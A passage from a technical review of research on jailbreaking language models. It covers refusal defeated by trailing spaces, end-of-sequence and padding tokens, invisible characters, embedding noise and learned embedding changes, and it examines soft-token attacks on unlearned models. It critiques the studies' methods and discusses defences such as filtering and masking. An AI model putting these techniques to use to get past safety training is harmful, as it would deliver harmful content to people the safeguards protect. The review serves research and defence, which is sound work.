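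In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024) report that a single space at the very end of the input, after the marker that opens the model's turn, could defeat refusal on the first try. They discovered this through an error in another experiment. The share of replies not judged to be refusals rose from 3% to 100% for Vicuna 1.5, from 8% to 62% for ChatGLM and from 21% to 58% for Mistral. Llama 2 stayed at 0% and Llama 3 reached 3%. The team identified refusals using only a list of phrases, but when they read 80 of the replies, they agreed with the result on 74. Users of a hosted chat service normally can't write anything after that marker, so the risk is mainly to people who run a model themselves and get its input format slightly wrong.

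### A shift towards the boundary

Yu and colleagues attribute their results to the added tokens moving the model's internal representation of a request towards a boundary between harmful and harmless requests. They say the tokens also draw little attention, so the model still answers the question.

For the first step, Yu and colleagues treat refusal as the output of an internal classifier. Let $z_-$ mean that the model classes a request $x$ as harmful and $z_+$ that it classes it as harmless. The probability of a reply $r$ is then

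$$P(r\mid x)=P(r\mid x,z_+)\,P(z_+\mid x)+P(r\mid x,z_-)\,P(z_-\mid x)$$

and refusal becomes less likely as $P(z_-\mid x)$ falls. This equation would hold for any two such classes. The evidence that end-of-sequence tokens lower $P(z_-\mid x)$ comes from maps of the models' activations.

To draw the maps, the team sampled 256 harmful requests from AdvBench and had ChatGPT change each one as little as possible to make it harmless. In the example they gave ChatGPT, a request about how to commit insider trading became one about how to prevent it. They recorded the activations for each request at the tenth layer from the end and projected them onto two dimensions. The harmful and harmless requests overlapped in models without alignment training and formed separate groups in aligned models. Adding end-of-sequence tokens moved the two groups closer together, clearly in the 7-billion-parameter Llama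 2 and more weakly in the 7-billion-parameter Gemma.

The maps don't match the success rates well. The clearest shift is in a model that complied with only 9% of requests, and there is no map for Vicuna or Tulu, where the attack worked best. A map also can't show that the shift causes compliance. That would take a causal test like those researchers have since run on refusal representations.

A small calculation shows another difficulty. Let $s$ be a harmful request's distance from the boundary, positive on the harmful side, and let $s_e$ be the same quantity for the end-of-sequence token. Suppose that adding tokens pulls the request towards the token's own position, with a weight $w$ that grows with the number of tokens:

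$$s'=(1-w)\,s+w\,s_e$$

Yu and colleagues place the token around the boundary. If the token lies exactly on the boundary, $s_e=0$ and $s'$ shrinks but never becomes negative, so the request approaches the boundary without crossing it. If the token lies slightly on the harmless side, the request crosses once $w>s/(s-s_e)$ and stays on that side however many tokens follow.

They also combined the tokens with an attack on Qwen that puts examples of compliance in the prompt. In the case they show, the model complied with five end-of-sequence tokens but refused again with six, which neither version of this simple picture predicts. They suggest that the extra token pushed the representation back to the harmful side. That is possible, but it would mean that a tiny change near the boundary can switch the reply between compliance and refusal, so much of the attack's success may come from having 19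 chances to land on the harmless side. It would also mean that the tokens make a model refuse some harmless requests, since those move towards the boundary too. Counting such refusals would be an easy way to test the explanation.

The combined attacks are the best evidence for the boundary account. On the larger Llama 2, the tokens alone succeeded on one request in 128, but adding them to GCG raised its success rate by more than 30 percentage points. This is what one would expect if the tokens move a request part of the way to the boundary and GCG moves it the rest of the way.

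The choice of token also matters. Yu and colleagues repeated the GPTFuzzer experiment on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma with other tokens in place of the end-of-sequence token. The special tokens for the start of a text and for unknown text helped a little. Padding tokens, punctuation, common words and two tokens that hardly occur in the training data didn't help, and some made the attack less effective. So the effect isn't just that any meaningless addition confuses the model, at least for this model and attack. The result fits the boundary account if the tokens that work lie nearer the boundary than those that don't.

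Lin and colleagues offer a rival explanation, that a token's effect depends on what usually follows it in the training data. In ordinary English text, tokenizers attach most spaces to the next word, and a space that stands alone most often precedes a number. A model whose reply starts with such a space therefore tends to produce a number, which begins a list, and a list is more likely to be an answer than a refusal. Lin and colleagues found that many affected models did begin with numbers after the added space, although none had done so without it. In Llama 2 and Llama 3, the most likely next tokens hardly changed. Similarly, an end-of-sequence token may lead the model to give less weight to the refusal it was about to begin, because an unrelated text usually follows that token in training. This conjecture would explain why the start-of-text token also helped and rare tokens didn't.

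### Little attention

The second step of the explanation is about why the model answers the original question and doesn't wander off. When a model processes a token, each of its attention heads assigns a weight to every token so far:

$$\alpha_i=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt d)}{\sum_j\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}$$

Here $q$ is a vector computed from the current token, $k_i$ is one computed from the $i$-th token, and $d$ is their length. The weights add up to 1, so any weight given to an added token is unavailable for the request. Yu and colleagues found that end-of-sequence tokens received much less weight than the tokens of a GCG suffix. In an example they give, the GCG suffix distracted the model, and its reply included stray words from the suffix.

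They measured this in a single head of the smaller Llama 2, which has 1,024 heads. The result is also in tension with the first step, because a token with little weight contributes little to that head's output. If end-of-sequence tokens shift the representation of the request, they must do so largely through other heads or layers, where the weights might be higher.

Studies of optimised suffixes suggest otherwise. In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) measured the ratio of attention on the harmful request with an attack to attention without it. On a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the median ratio fell from about 0.8 at the start of a GCG run to about 0.3 at the end. The ratio also fell on three other models, and with attacks that rewrite a template or fill the prompt with examples. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) adds causal evidence. Copying the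 attention outputs of a successful GCG attack into a failed one, only at the template tokens just before the reply, made most of the failed attacks succeed.

Neither study tested end-of-sequence tokens, which may work differently. But if a model can lose most of its attention to a request and still answer it harmfully, keeping that attention isn't necessary for an on-topic answer. The model's accuracy on questions with known answers would be better evidence that it still understands. Lin and colleagues tested this for their added space, using Mistral on a set of school mathematics problems, and found only a small drop in accuracy.

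### Padding tokens

Padding tokens, another kind of special token, fill shorter requests up to the length of the longest when software runs several at once. A mask makes the model ignore them, but programmers sometimes leave it out by mistake. Some software also uses the end-of-sequence token as padding. In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) imitated the missing mask on ten models by placing unmasked padding before each request.

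They report attack success for one model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, on 200 HarmBench requests. It mostly refused when given fewer than 32 padding tokens, but complied with 77.5% of requests when given 128. Every request received the same amount of padding, so this figure doesn't depend on picking the best of many tries, and the model had substantial safety training. On Llama 3, a close relative, Yu and colleagues' tokens reached only 5.5%. A safety classifier judged the replies, so the 77.5% figure measures whether they were harmful, not whether they were correct.

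Padding affected other models very differently. Llama 2 stopped producing coherent text at about eight padding tokens, while the Gemma models were barely affected and some of their quality scores improved. Yu and colleagues found that padding didn't help the attack on Gemma, but both teams used the same 2-billion-parameter Gemma, and padding may simply have little effect on that model. The result might have been the opposite on Llama 3.1.

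Himelstein and colleagues also measured how well the models' activations separated harmful requests from harmless ones. Under the boundary account, the two groups should merge as the padding grows. In most models the separation fell slightly, but it had no clear relationship with the amount of padding. This doesn't refute the account, because tokens placed before a request may act differently from tokens placed after it, but it makes merging seem less likely as a general explanation for why special tokens work.

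### Invisible characters

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Imperceptible Jailbreaking Against Large Language Models*, used characters that are invisible when placed after ordinary letters. A request with hundreds of them looks unchanged on a screen, but the tokenizer still converts them into tokens. Like added end-of-sequence tokens, these characters defeat refusal without adding meaning, but the attack finds them through a search similar to GCG's. For each request, it repeatedly changes the suffix and keeps the changes that make an affirmative first word more likely. It then reuses successful suffixes on requests that failed.

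Gao and colleagues included the right control, a random sequence of the same characters. They measured the rates on 50 AdvBench requests and counted a reply only if a GPT-4 judge gave it the highest score.

| Model | Request alone | Random invisible characters | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5, 13 billion parameters | 0% | 16% | 100% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 0% | 2% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0% | 0% | 80% |
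| Mistral, 7 billion | 12% | 28% | 100% |

The random characters had some effect on Vicuna and Mistral and almost none on the Llama models, much like the added space and the end-of-sequence tokens. Nearly all the success on the Llama models came from the search. The evaluation allowed several random replies per request, and Llama 3.1 needed more of them than the other models.

Gao and colleagues show details for only one example. In the plain request, the harmful words had the most influence on the choice between "Sure" and "Sorry", but under attack the invisible suffix had the most influence. Yu and colleagues describe the opposite, with the added tokens receiving little attention. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Yu and colleagues measured attention weights, while Gao and colleagues measured influence on the first word.

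### Filtering and training

The obvious defence against special tokens is to keep them out of user input. A provider's software can treat the text of an end-of-sequence token as ordinary characters, or delete it, so that the token never reaches the model. In 2024 Yu and colleagues cited a report that ChatGPT's web interface did this. A year later they probed the APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Qwen and reported that none filtered the tokens. They call these services similarly vulnerable, but the missing filter alone doesn't show this, since a model can receive the token and still refuse.

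Filtering takes little effort and is worth doing, but in *MetaBreak*, Zhu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that removing special tokens from user input protects online services less than one might expect. A filter also can't remove spaces and punctuation without damaging ordinary text, and removing the invisible characters would change how some emoji look. Filtering doesn't protect open-weight models, because users run the software themselves. Padding has a simpler remedy. Himelstein and colleagues recommend that operators always mask it, which restores the conditions under which the model learned to refuse.

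Yu and colleagues also propose adding end-of-sequence tokens to the safety training data, so that the model learns to refuse harmful requests that contain them. They did not test this in the 2024 version. The closest test is by Lin and colleagues, who fine-tuned two copies of Vicuna on the same 1,000 instructions, one with the extra space and one without. The space attack then succeeded on 23% of requests for the first copy and 99% for the second. Attacks using other punctuation marks still worked on the first copy.

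Vega and colleagues found a similar pattern in a version of Zephyr, an open chat model, that had been adversarially trained on 20-token GCG suffixes. It resisted random suffixes of about that length or longer, but was less resistant to shorter ones. It also refused more harmless questions when they ended in a random string, often with the exact refusal sentence from its training. The model had apparently learned to refuse whenever a prompt had a long meaningless ending. Vega and colleagues suggest adding similar endings to harmless requests during training, so that the ending alone no longer predicts a refusal.

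## Random noise and learned changes in the request's own vectors

Soft tokens, end-of-sequence tokens and invisible characters all add positions to the model's input. The extra positions might themselves weaken refusal, for instance by putting distance between the request and the start of the reply. They aren't necessary, though, because refusal was defeated on small open-weight models in two experiments from 2026 that changed only the request's vectors and kept the number of tokens fixed.

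### Adding noise

Dubey and colleagues make about the simplest change possible. If $E$ is the grid of embeddings for a request, the model receives

$$E+Z,\qquad Z_{ij}\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

where every entry of $Z$ is an independent random number with mean zero and typical size $\sigma$. The noise covers the whole formatted prompt but not the tokens that the model generates afterwards. If the reply isn't harmful, they draw new noise and try again. The method needs no gradient and no affirmative target, only a suitable $\sigma$ for each model.

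They tested it on JailbreakBench, a collection of 100 harmful requests in ten categories. Claude Opus 4.6 sorted the replies into safe, unsafe and degenerate (off-topic, garbled or looping), and the team manually checked every reply marked unsafe.

| Model | Request alone, 20 tries | Soft tokens, 20 tries | Noise, 20 tries | Average tries with noise until first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 8% | 58% | 100% | 1.8 |
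| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 13% | 95% | 93% | 9.0 |
| Phi-4-mini, 3.8 billion | 16% | 75% | 100% | 1.7 |
| GLM-4, 9 billion | 56% | 88% | 100% | 1.4 |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | 97% | 100% | 100% | 1.7 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 99% | 70% | 100% | 1.6 |

Random noise in the request's vectors got past refusal for all 100 requests on all six models, with extra tries on Qwen2.5. The mean success rate was 81% for soft tokens and 48% for unmodified requests.

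This evidence of latent capability is about as clean as the end-of-sequence results, because random noise can't encode an answer and choosing among 20 draws adds only about four bits of information.

It may seem odd that the request survives at all. On three of the models the noise was more than twice as long as the embeddings themselves, which Dubey and colleagues call remarkable and leave for future work. Part of the explanation is probably geometric. Take a token with embedding $e$ and another with embedding $f$. Noise $z$ moves the first closer to $f$ than to its own starting point only if

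$$z\cdot\frac{f-e}{\|f-e\|}>\tfrac12\|f-e\|$$

The left side is a single random number with standard deviation $\sigma$. If embeddings have 4,096 numbers and the noise is twice as long as $e$, then $\sigma=2\|e\|/\sqrt{4096}=\|e\|/32$. For two equally long embeddings at right angles, the right side is about $0.71\|e\|$, or 23 standard deviations. Although the noise is long, its component in any one direction is small, so it almost never turns one word into another. This explains why the model can still read the request, but not why it stops refusing.

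### What the comparison shows

The noise itself, not repeated sampling, must account for most of the result on Llama 3.1. Without noise, 92 of the 100 requests produced no harmful reply in 20 tries, so at most 8% of all replies were harmful. With noise, the first harmful reply took an average of 1.8 tries, which implies that more than half of the replies were harmful.

The comparison with soft tokens is less convincing. SmolLM3 and Mistral complied with nearly everything without any attack, so only the other four models are useful for testing whether an attack overcomes refusal. On those four, the mean success rates after 20 tries are 23% for the request alone, 79% for soft tokens and 98% for noise. On Qwen2.5, soft tokens were slightly ahead after 20 tries, and noise reached 100% only because the team allowed it up to 160 tries. If a request succeeds 1% of the time, increasing the number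 of independent tries from 20 to 160 raises the chance of at least one success from 18% to 80%.

The Mistral result also lowers the average for soft tokens. All five rival attacks scored lower on Mistral than the plain request did. An attacker would therefore not use soft tokens on Mistral, which would raise their mean across the six models to about 86%.

A more basic problem is that the two attacks' 20 tries weren't equivalent. The soft-token attack found one set of vectors and drew 20 replies from it, and Dubey and colleagues note that such replies were typically all of one kind. The noise attack changed the input differently on each try. Dubey and colleagues also picked $\sigma$ for each model by trying several values on a sample of harmful requests, apparently without keeping that sample separate from the test.

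Some of the requests that only noise could break are doubtful too. The paper lists eight such request-model pairs, and seven of them involve requests for medical or investment advice. Whether a generic answer to these is harmful depends heavily on the judge. The paper also names two more serious requests that it says no other method broke on any model, but this contradicts its own results, in which soft tokens broke all 100 requests on SmolLM3.

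### A fair sampling control

Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, treat an attack as a budget to divide between improving the input and drawing replies:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(C_t^{\text{opt}}+\sum_{k=1}^{n_t}C_{t,k}^{\text{sample}}\Big)\le B$$

Here $C_t^{\text{opt}}$ is the computation used by the $t$-th optimisation step, $n_t$ is the number of replies sampled after it, and $C_{t,k}^{\text{sample}}$ is the computation used to generate the $k$-th reply. GCG, which searches over real tokens, normally uses less than 0.01% of its computation to generate its single final reply. Shifting some computation from optimisation to sampling raised the success rates of existing attacks by up to 37 percentage points with the same total computation. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for such experiments, therefore records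 the computation used for optimisation and sampling separately.

The number of replies an attack may produce per request can change which attack ranks higher. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that rewrites the request with one that wraps it in a story. On Vicuna, rewriting led by 32 points under the original settings but trailed by 50 points when both attacks were limited to five replies per request. However, this change also cut the number of separate searches that rewriting could run.

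A fair control for the noise experiment would give every method, including the unmodified request, the same number of replies, with 160 each if any method needs 160. Soft tokens would get a new random start for each try. The researchers would fix $\sigma$ on requests outside the test and report both the share of individual replies that are harmful and the share of requests broken at least once. Each noisy try involved both new noise and new random sampling of tokens. To see which matters more, the researchers could draw many replies from one noise sample and, separately, one deterministic reply from each of many noise samples. Adding random typing errors as another condition would show whether noise in the vectors achieves anything that noise in the text doesn't.

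My guess is that noise would still beat the unmodified request easily under these rules. Its lead over soft tokens is much less certain.

### Is refusal unusually fragile?

Under the thin-layer hypothesis, noise removes refusal because refusal was added to the model's other abilities and is more fragile than they are. Alternatively, noise may damage everything a model does, and safety researchers measure only the damage to refusal.

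Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, added randomness deeper inside the model. They used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector $v$ to the activations $x$ of the tokens at one layer:

$$x'=x+\alpha v$$

Researchers usually choose $v$ to strengthen some concept, but random vectors raised compliance with JailbreakBench requests from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model and the request. The highest rate was for malware requests on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Across all categories, the rate was 17% for that model and 10% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. A later version of *The Rogue Scalpel* reports a lower range of 1–13%, probably in part because the steering was weaker.

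These rates are averages over 1,000 random vectors, with one deterministic reply for each vector and request. Even at 10% per try, 88% of requests would succeed at least once in 20 independent tries. The judge was instructed to count incoherent replies as safe, so garbled text shouldn't inflate the figures.

Korznikov and colleagues then averaged 20 random vectors that had each made the model comply with the same request. On Falcon 3, the averaged vector raised compliance with the other requests from 5.7% to 63.4%. Averaging shrinks the unrelated parts of the vectors relative to what they share, by a factor of up to $\sqrt{20}\approx4.5$. So the successful vectors apparently had something in common, and refusal on this model is more sensitive to some directions than others. The method worked on most models, but on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 the average did worse than random vectors.

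The shared part may not be the refusal direction. The team also steered with vectors for harmless concepts such as brand identity, and these broke refusal about as often as random ones, or more often. The 30 most effective had almost no overlap with the refusal direction (mean cosine similarity of 0.03).

None of the work above compares refusal with other abilities. Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, come closer. They added fresh noise at every layer and found that harmful output rose by up to 27%. They report that step-by-step reasoning largely survives noise, which would make refusal the more fragile of the two, but the evidence for this comparison is thin. The reasoning test used one model and 15 competition mathematics problems. The model solved 4 problems without noise, an average of 3.2 to 4.2 at the three lowest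 noise levels, and 0.8 to 1.8 at the three highest. Even without noise, it gave harmful replies to 71% of requests, so it had little refusal for noise to weaken.

In another experiment, however, Shahani and Scheutz fine-tuned a small Gemma model on school mathematics for different lengths of time. Strong noise reduced all the versions to similar scores, wiping out the benefit of extra training on an ordinary skill. They take this as evidence that deeper safety training gives no extra protection, but the experiment didn't involve safety training. The result fits better with the idea that noise damages fine-tuned behaviour in general.

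In some models, refusal evidently fails before comprehension as the embeddings are changed more. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding Poisoning*, gradually increased a change to the embeddings of ten harmful requests to Llama 2. The model first refused, then gave a disorderly mixture of harmful and partly off-topic replies, and finally lost the subject or produced nonsense. Dubey and colleagues likewise found that the share of harmful replies rose with the noise, then fell as degenerate replies took over. But Shahani and Scheutz found no middle stage of harmful replies in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which went straight from coherent refusals to incoherence. They suggest that its reinforcement learning, which rewarded harmlessness, built refusal in more deeply. The same model did comply under random steering, so its resistance may be specific to the kind of noise they used.

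Refusal seems more fragile than basic comprehension on most of the models tested. Whether it is more fragile than other fine-tuned skills is still an open question. The missing experiment would apply the same noise to one model and measure both refusal and accuracy on harmless questions. It would need to compare single replies, because an attacker can sample 20 replies and use the only one that works, while an accuracy score averages over all 20.

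### Learning the change instead

Prompt Embedding Optimization, the attack that Li and colleagues proposed in April 2026, also alters the request's own vectors but uses gradients to decide how. It starts from the original embeddings $E^{(0)}$ and minimises

$$\mathcal L(E)=-\sum_{j}\log p_\theta(y_j\mid E,\,y_{<j})+\lambda\,\|E-E^{(0)}\|_2^2$$

The first term is the usual loss for an affirmative target $y$. The second is a penalty that grows as the vectors move away from their starting values, which should preserve the request's meaning. Replacing each optimised vector with the nearest vocabulary token recovered the original text exactly on every model. This is only weak evidence that the meaning was preserved, because adding even a long random noise vector to each starting vector would usually give the same result.

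If a reply contains a refusal phrase, the attack restarts from the original vectors with a longer target that also includes the start of a list or heading. It makes up to four such passes. The rates below are for AdvBench.

| Model | Soft tokens, no refusal phrase | In place, first pass, no refusal phrase | In place, all passes, no refusal phrase | In place, all passes, judged harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
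| Vicuna, 7 billion parameters | 69.8% | 47.7% | 70.6% | 78.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 40.6% | 21.7% | 59.6% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 18.9% | 19.2% | 38.7% | 72.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 82.7% | 62.1% | 88.3% | 75.6% |

Under the two judges, soft tokens reached only 18–49% on the same requests. Li and colleagues conclude that changing existing vectors works better than appending new ones. The table doesn't really establish this, because soft tokens got one pass and a single target, while the in-place attack got four targets. After one pass each, the in-place attack was well behind on three models and level on the fourth, as measured by the phrase list. That list is a poor measure, and the in-place attack might already have been ahead on judged harm, but Li and colleagues report only phrase-list results between passes. Testing soft tokens with the same four targets would show which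 method works better.

The in-place attack can also adjust more numbers. If each token's embedding has 4,096 numbers, a 30-token request has 122,880, six times as many as five soft tokens. But the targets, like those for soft tokens, contain no harmful detail, so any such detail in the output most likely comes from the model.

On HarmBench, the attack failed against all four models on 36% of requests. If success on one model were independent of success on another, this would have happened on about 9%. On AdvBench, the attack failed against all four on under 5% of requests. Some HarmBench requests are evidently hard for this attack on all these models. Small models may lack the ability to answer those requests, or the attack's targets may fit the requests poorly, but success rates alone don't show which explanation is right.

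### Altered embeddings in model files

Noise and learned changes, like soft tokens, require write access to the input vectors. Yuan and colleagues describe how an attacker could get around this by distributing a model with code that alters the embeddings of certain harmful requests as the model runs. The model's parameters and the user's text stay the same, so checks on either would find nothing. The researchers report an average success rate of 96% on six open-weight models, with ordinary performance preserved.

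The person typing the request then needs no technical skill, but the attacker must persuade people to run an untrusted package. An attacker who can do that could also distribute a model with its safety training removed, so the main advantage of hidden embedding changes is that they are harder to detect. Yuan and colleagues call for integrity checks on the embeddings. Refusing to run code bundled with a downloaded model would be a simpler precaution against this version of the attack.

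## Models trained to forget, and a control test of soft prompts

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Researchers can choose harmless data with known answers, which makes unlearning a safer way than harmful requests to test whether an embedding attack brings back real knowledge. Schwinn and colleagues attacked a version of Llama 2 that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. If soft tokens make this model name Harry's godfather correctly, either the name was still in the model or the soft tokens supplied it.

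### What the attack brought back

The test had 55 short questions, and a reply counted as correct if it contained the right keyword. GPT-4 wrote an affirmative target for each question, and the team checked by hand that no target revealed the answer. The team then ran the same optimisation used for harmful requests.

| Model and number of chances | Questions answered |
|---|---|
| Original Llama 2, one reply | 34.5% |
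| Unlearned model, one reply | 3.6% |
| Unlearned model, any of 100 random samples, no attack | 27.8% |
| Unlearned model, soft tokens, any of 100 steps, final layer only | 25.5% |
| Unlearned model, soft tokens, any of 100 steps, all layers | 30.9% |
| Unlearned model, soft tokens combined with random samples | 38.2% |

The attack raised the unlearned model's score from 3.6% to 30.9%, close to the original model's 34.5%. But the original model had one chance at each question, while the attacked model had a new chance after each of 100 optimisation steps. The 30.9% also counts answers that the researchers read out of the model's intermediate layers by converting the activations there into tokens. Llama 2 has 32 layers, so the attack had up to 3,200 chances per question, although the first 16 layers contributed nothing. The researchers did not give the original model 100 chances, so it is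 unclear how much of that model's knowledge the attack recovered. The combined attack even scored higher than the original model, so the two scores can't be on the same scale.

Random sampling is a fairer baseline, and the model did not answer more questions with soft tokens than with random sampling. Counting only the final layer, it answered about one fewer. But correct answers were more frequent with soft tokens, making up 9.7% of the replies that began with the intended opening, compared with 3.6% of the random samples. The baseline's results are slightly inflated because the team chose its temperature (how freely the model picks less likely tokens) by trying several values on the same questions.

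In one respect, the sampling result is better evidence than the attack that the knowledge survived. The input contains no soft tokens, so the answers could only have come from the model and the selection of the best reply. Choosing one reply in 100 adds at most $\log_2 100\approx6.6$ bits per question, which may be enough to guess "Fluffy" as a dog's name but not to produce an invented word. The attacked model's published replies include Quidditch, Hogsmeade and Aragog, which 100 guesses would be unlikely to produce.

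Universal soft tokens worked better here than individual ones, and using fewer tokens improved the results. A single soft token optimised on a quarter of the questions got the model to answer 28.6% of the others, again counting all layers. With 20 soft tokens and only the final layer counted, it answered 7.1%, or three questions out of 42. Schwinn and colleagues again blame overfitting to the opening.

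They repeated the attack on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about fictional authors. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on the whole set, then used two methods to make the model unlearn 1% of it. They scored replies with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a reply shares with the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The unlearned models scored 0.28 and 0.26 without an attack and between 0.49 and 0.54 with one. On questions not used in the optimisation, the scores were between 0.46 and 0.52.

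The opening was always "Sure, the answer is", so it contained none of the answers. But a reply can share many words with the reference just by restating the question, and a score taken from the best of 100 replies will rise somewhat by chance. The paper describes this score as the minimum over the replies, presumably meaning the maximum. Running the same attack on a Llama 2 never trained on TOFU would show how much of the rise comes from these effects, but Schwinn and colleagues don't report such a run.

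### The same answers from models that never knew them

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, did attack models that had never seen the data. They also changed the goal of the optimisation. Instead of an agreeable opening, they optimised for the complete answer $c$:

$$\max_a\ \log p_\theta(c\mid[e;a])$$

where $e$ is the question's embeddings and $a$ the soft tokens after it. If the optimisation failed within 3,000 steps, they doubled the number of soft tokens and tried again, up to a maximum of 16. The number needed was meant to measure how well a model had forgotten. If unlearning works, an answer should take more soft tokens to extract afterwards than before.

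They tested seven unlearning methods on TOFU:

- Gradient ascent runs training backwards on the data to be forgotten, making the correct answers less likely.
- Gradient difference does the same while continuing ordinary training on the data to be kept.
- Refusal training teaches the model to decline the questions.
- A distillation method uses another model's outputs as a guide.
- Negative preference optimisation treats the unwanted answers as the rejected side of a preference.
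- The last two methods combine negative preference optimisation with gradient difference and with distillation.

The table gives the average number of soft tokens needed per answer.

| Model | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Llama 3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on TOFU, no unlearning | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Refusal training | 3.40 | 3.33 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.34 | 3.21 |
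| Gradient difference | 3.06 | 3.11 |
| Distillation | 3.08 | 3.12 |
| Negative preference optimisation (NPO) | 3.11 | 3.12 |
| NPO with gradient difference | 3.15 | 3.16 |
| NPO with distillation | 3.23 | 3.24 |

About three soft tokens were enough to elicit the answers, whether a model had learned them, unlearned them or never been trained on them. Llama 2 is the cleaner case because Llama 3 came out after TOFU and could in principle have been trained on it. When Chen and colleagues allowed 10,000 optimisation steps instead of 3,000, one or two soft tokens were enough for every answer. The number of tokens needed therefore seems to depend more on how long the optimiser runs than on whether the model has learned the answers.

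The team compared every pair of models with a t-test and found no significant difference. The smallest p-value was 0.509, for Llama 2 with refusal training against Llama 2 without unlearning. This doesn't prove that the models are equal, because the test could easily have missed a difference. The published averages, standard deviations and p-value imply about 46 observations per model and a 95% confidence interval for the difference of roughly $-0.9$ to $1.8$ soft tokens. Refusal training could have raised the number of soft tokens needed by more than half without the test detecting it. To support a claim of equality, the team would have had to name the largest difference it considered negligible and show that the whole interval fell within that limit.

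Soft tokens made Llama 2 produce facts about invented people who were not in its training data, so a correct answer under this attack can't be evidence that the model had already learned it. This is the paper's main point, and it doesn't depend on the t-tests.

The Harry Potter results are less informative. Chen and colleagues used 20 question-and-answer pairs written by Llama 2, along with passages published by the unlearned model's developers. The unlearned model needed between 4.1 and 6.5 soft tokens on average, depending on the prompt format, and three unusually hard prompts pushed these averages up. Llama 3, which had not unlearned the books, needed 5.6. The team left out the original Llama 2, the natural comparison, because it had written the question-and-answer pairs. They also mention in passing that, in a chat format, the unlearned model revealed all the supposedly forgotten information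 when they rephrased the questions by hand. Like the sampling result, this is evidence, obtained without learned vectors, that the knowledge survived.

In the last experiment, Chen and colleagues removed the question and optimised soft tokens to make the models print random strings of letters, digits and punctuation. One soft token could produce 150 random characters, and ten could produce over 400. (The paper's introduction gives these lengths in tokens, but its abstract and results give them in characters.) Some runs needed up to ten restarts. The strings almost certainly never appeared in any training data, and no character helps to predict the next, so all the information must have come from the soft tokens.

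### How much text a vector can hold

The strings used 94 different characters. A random string of 150 therefore contains

$$150\times\log_2 94\approx983\ \text{bits}$$

while one vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has room for 65,536. The string fills about 1.5% of it. Chen and colleagues note that 150 characters is already longer than any text in TOFU.

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, had measured this kind of control more systematically. Fort altered the vectors at the first $a$ positions of a prompt, just after the embedding layer, to make the model output a random sequence of $t$ tokens exactly. The longest sequence for which half the attempts succeeded grew in proportion to the number of altered positions:

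$$t_{\max}=\kappa a$$

The constant $\kappa$ is the number of output tokens that one altered position can control. It ranged from 24 for a model with 70 million parameters to 128 for one with 1.4 billion. In the smallest of these models, placing up to 100 ordinary tokens between the altered position and the output didn't weaken the control.

Fort also expressed the result in bits. If the vectors have $d$ numbers of $p$ bits each and the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, the number of input bits needed to control one output bit is

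$$\chi=\frac{dp}{\kappa\log_2V}$$

For the model with 1.4 billion parameters, one position holds $2{,}048\times16=32{,}768$ bits and controls about 128 tokens of 15.6 bits each, or about 2,000 bits, so the ratio $\chi\approx16$. Across the five models in the same family, $\chi$ stayed between 15 and 25, which Fort calls remarkably constant. However, $\chi$ was 49 for a model from another developer, so the law gives only a rough estimate for a new model.

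A ratio between 15 and 25 predicts that a vector of 65,536 bits can control roughly 2,600 to 4,400 bits, or 400 to 670 random characters. Chen and colleagues controlled 150 characters with one soft token. With ten soft tokens they controlled less than three times as many, although the law predicts ten times as many. They attribute the 400-character limit to computing time, and their figures are best read as the results of their optimiser rather than the capacity of the vectors.

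Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, came close to the predicted capacity. They optimised one vector to make the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reproduce a given text. The model reproduced 792 tokens of random words and 1,568 tokens of prose. The vector contributed nearly the same number of bits in both cases, about 4,500 for random words and 4,900 for passages from old novels. Prose can be longer because the model predicts much of it unaided, so the vector supplies only the rest. Capacity grew almost linearly with the number of vectors, as in Fort's law.

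They also compared the novels, which were probably in the training data, with fan fiction published after the models' release. The limit was 1,568 tokens for both. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that having seen the data made no visible difference. However, a model rarely memorises a whole novel word for word, so having seen the novels may not have helped much.

Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, found a flaw in how Kuratov and colleagues had measured the number of tokens one vector can store. The original test accepted 99% accuracy and gave the model the correct preceding tokens at every step. When the model had to continue from its own output, it often went wrong at the first or second token and never recovered. Tarasov and colleagues therefore lengthened the text one token at a time and required perfect reproduction. Even under this stricter test,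 one vector held 1,438 tokens on average.

A learned vector can evidently make a model recite a text that the model can't then reason about. Placing such a vector in front of the passage it encoded lowered Llama 3.1's accuracy at choosing a sensible continuation from 61.9% to about 41%, where guessing would give 25%. When the model had to write out answers to exam questions, accuracy dropped to nearly zero. A random vector in the same place did little harm.

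### Recalled or injected

The capacity results show that a soft token could carry an answer. Whether it does depends on whether the optimiser ever had the answer. Let $A$ be the optimisation procedure, $x$ the question, $c$ the correct answer and $y$ an opening that does not contain it. The two attacks produce

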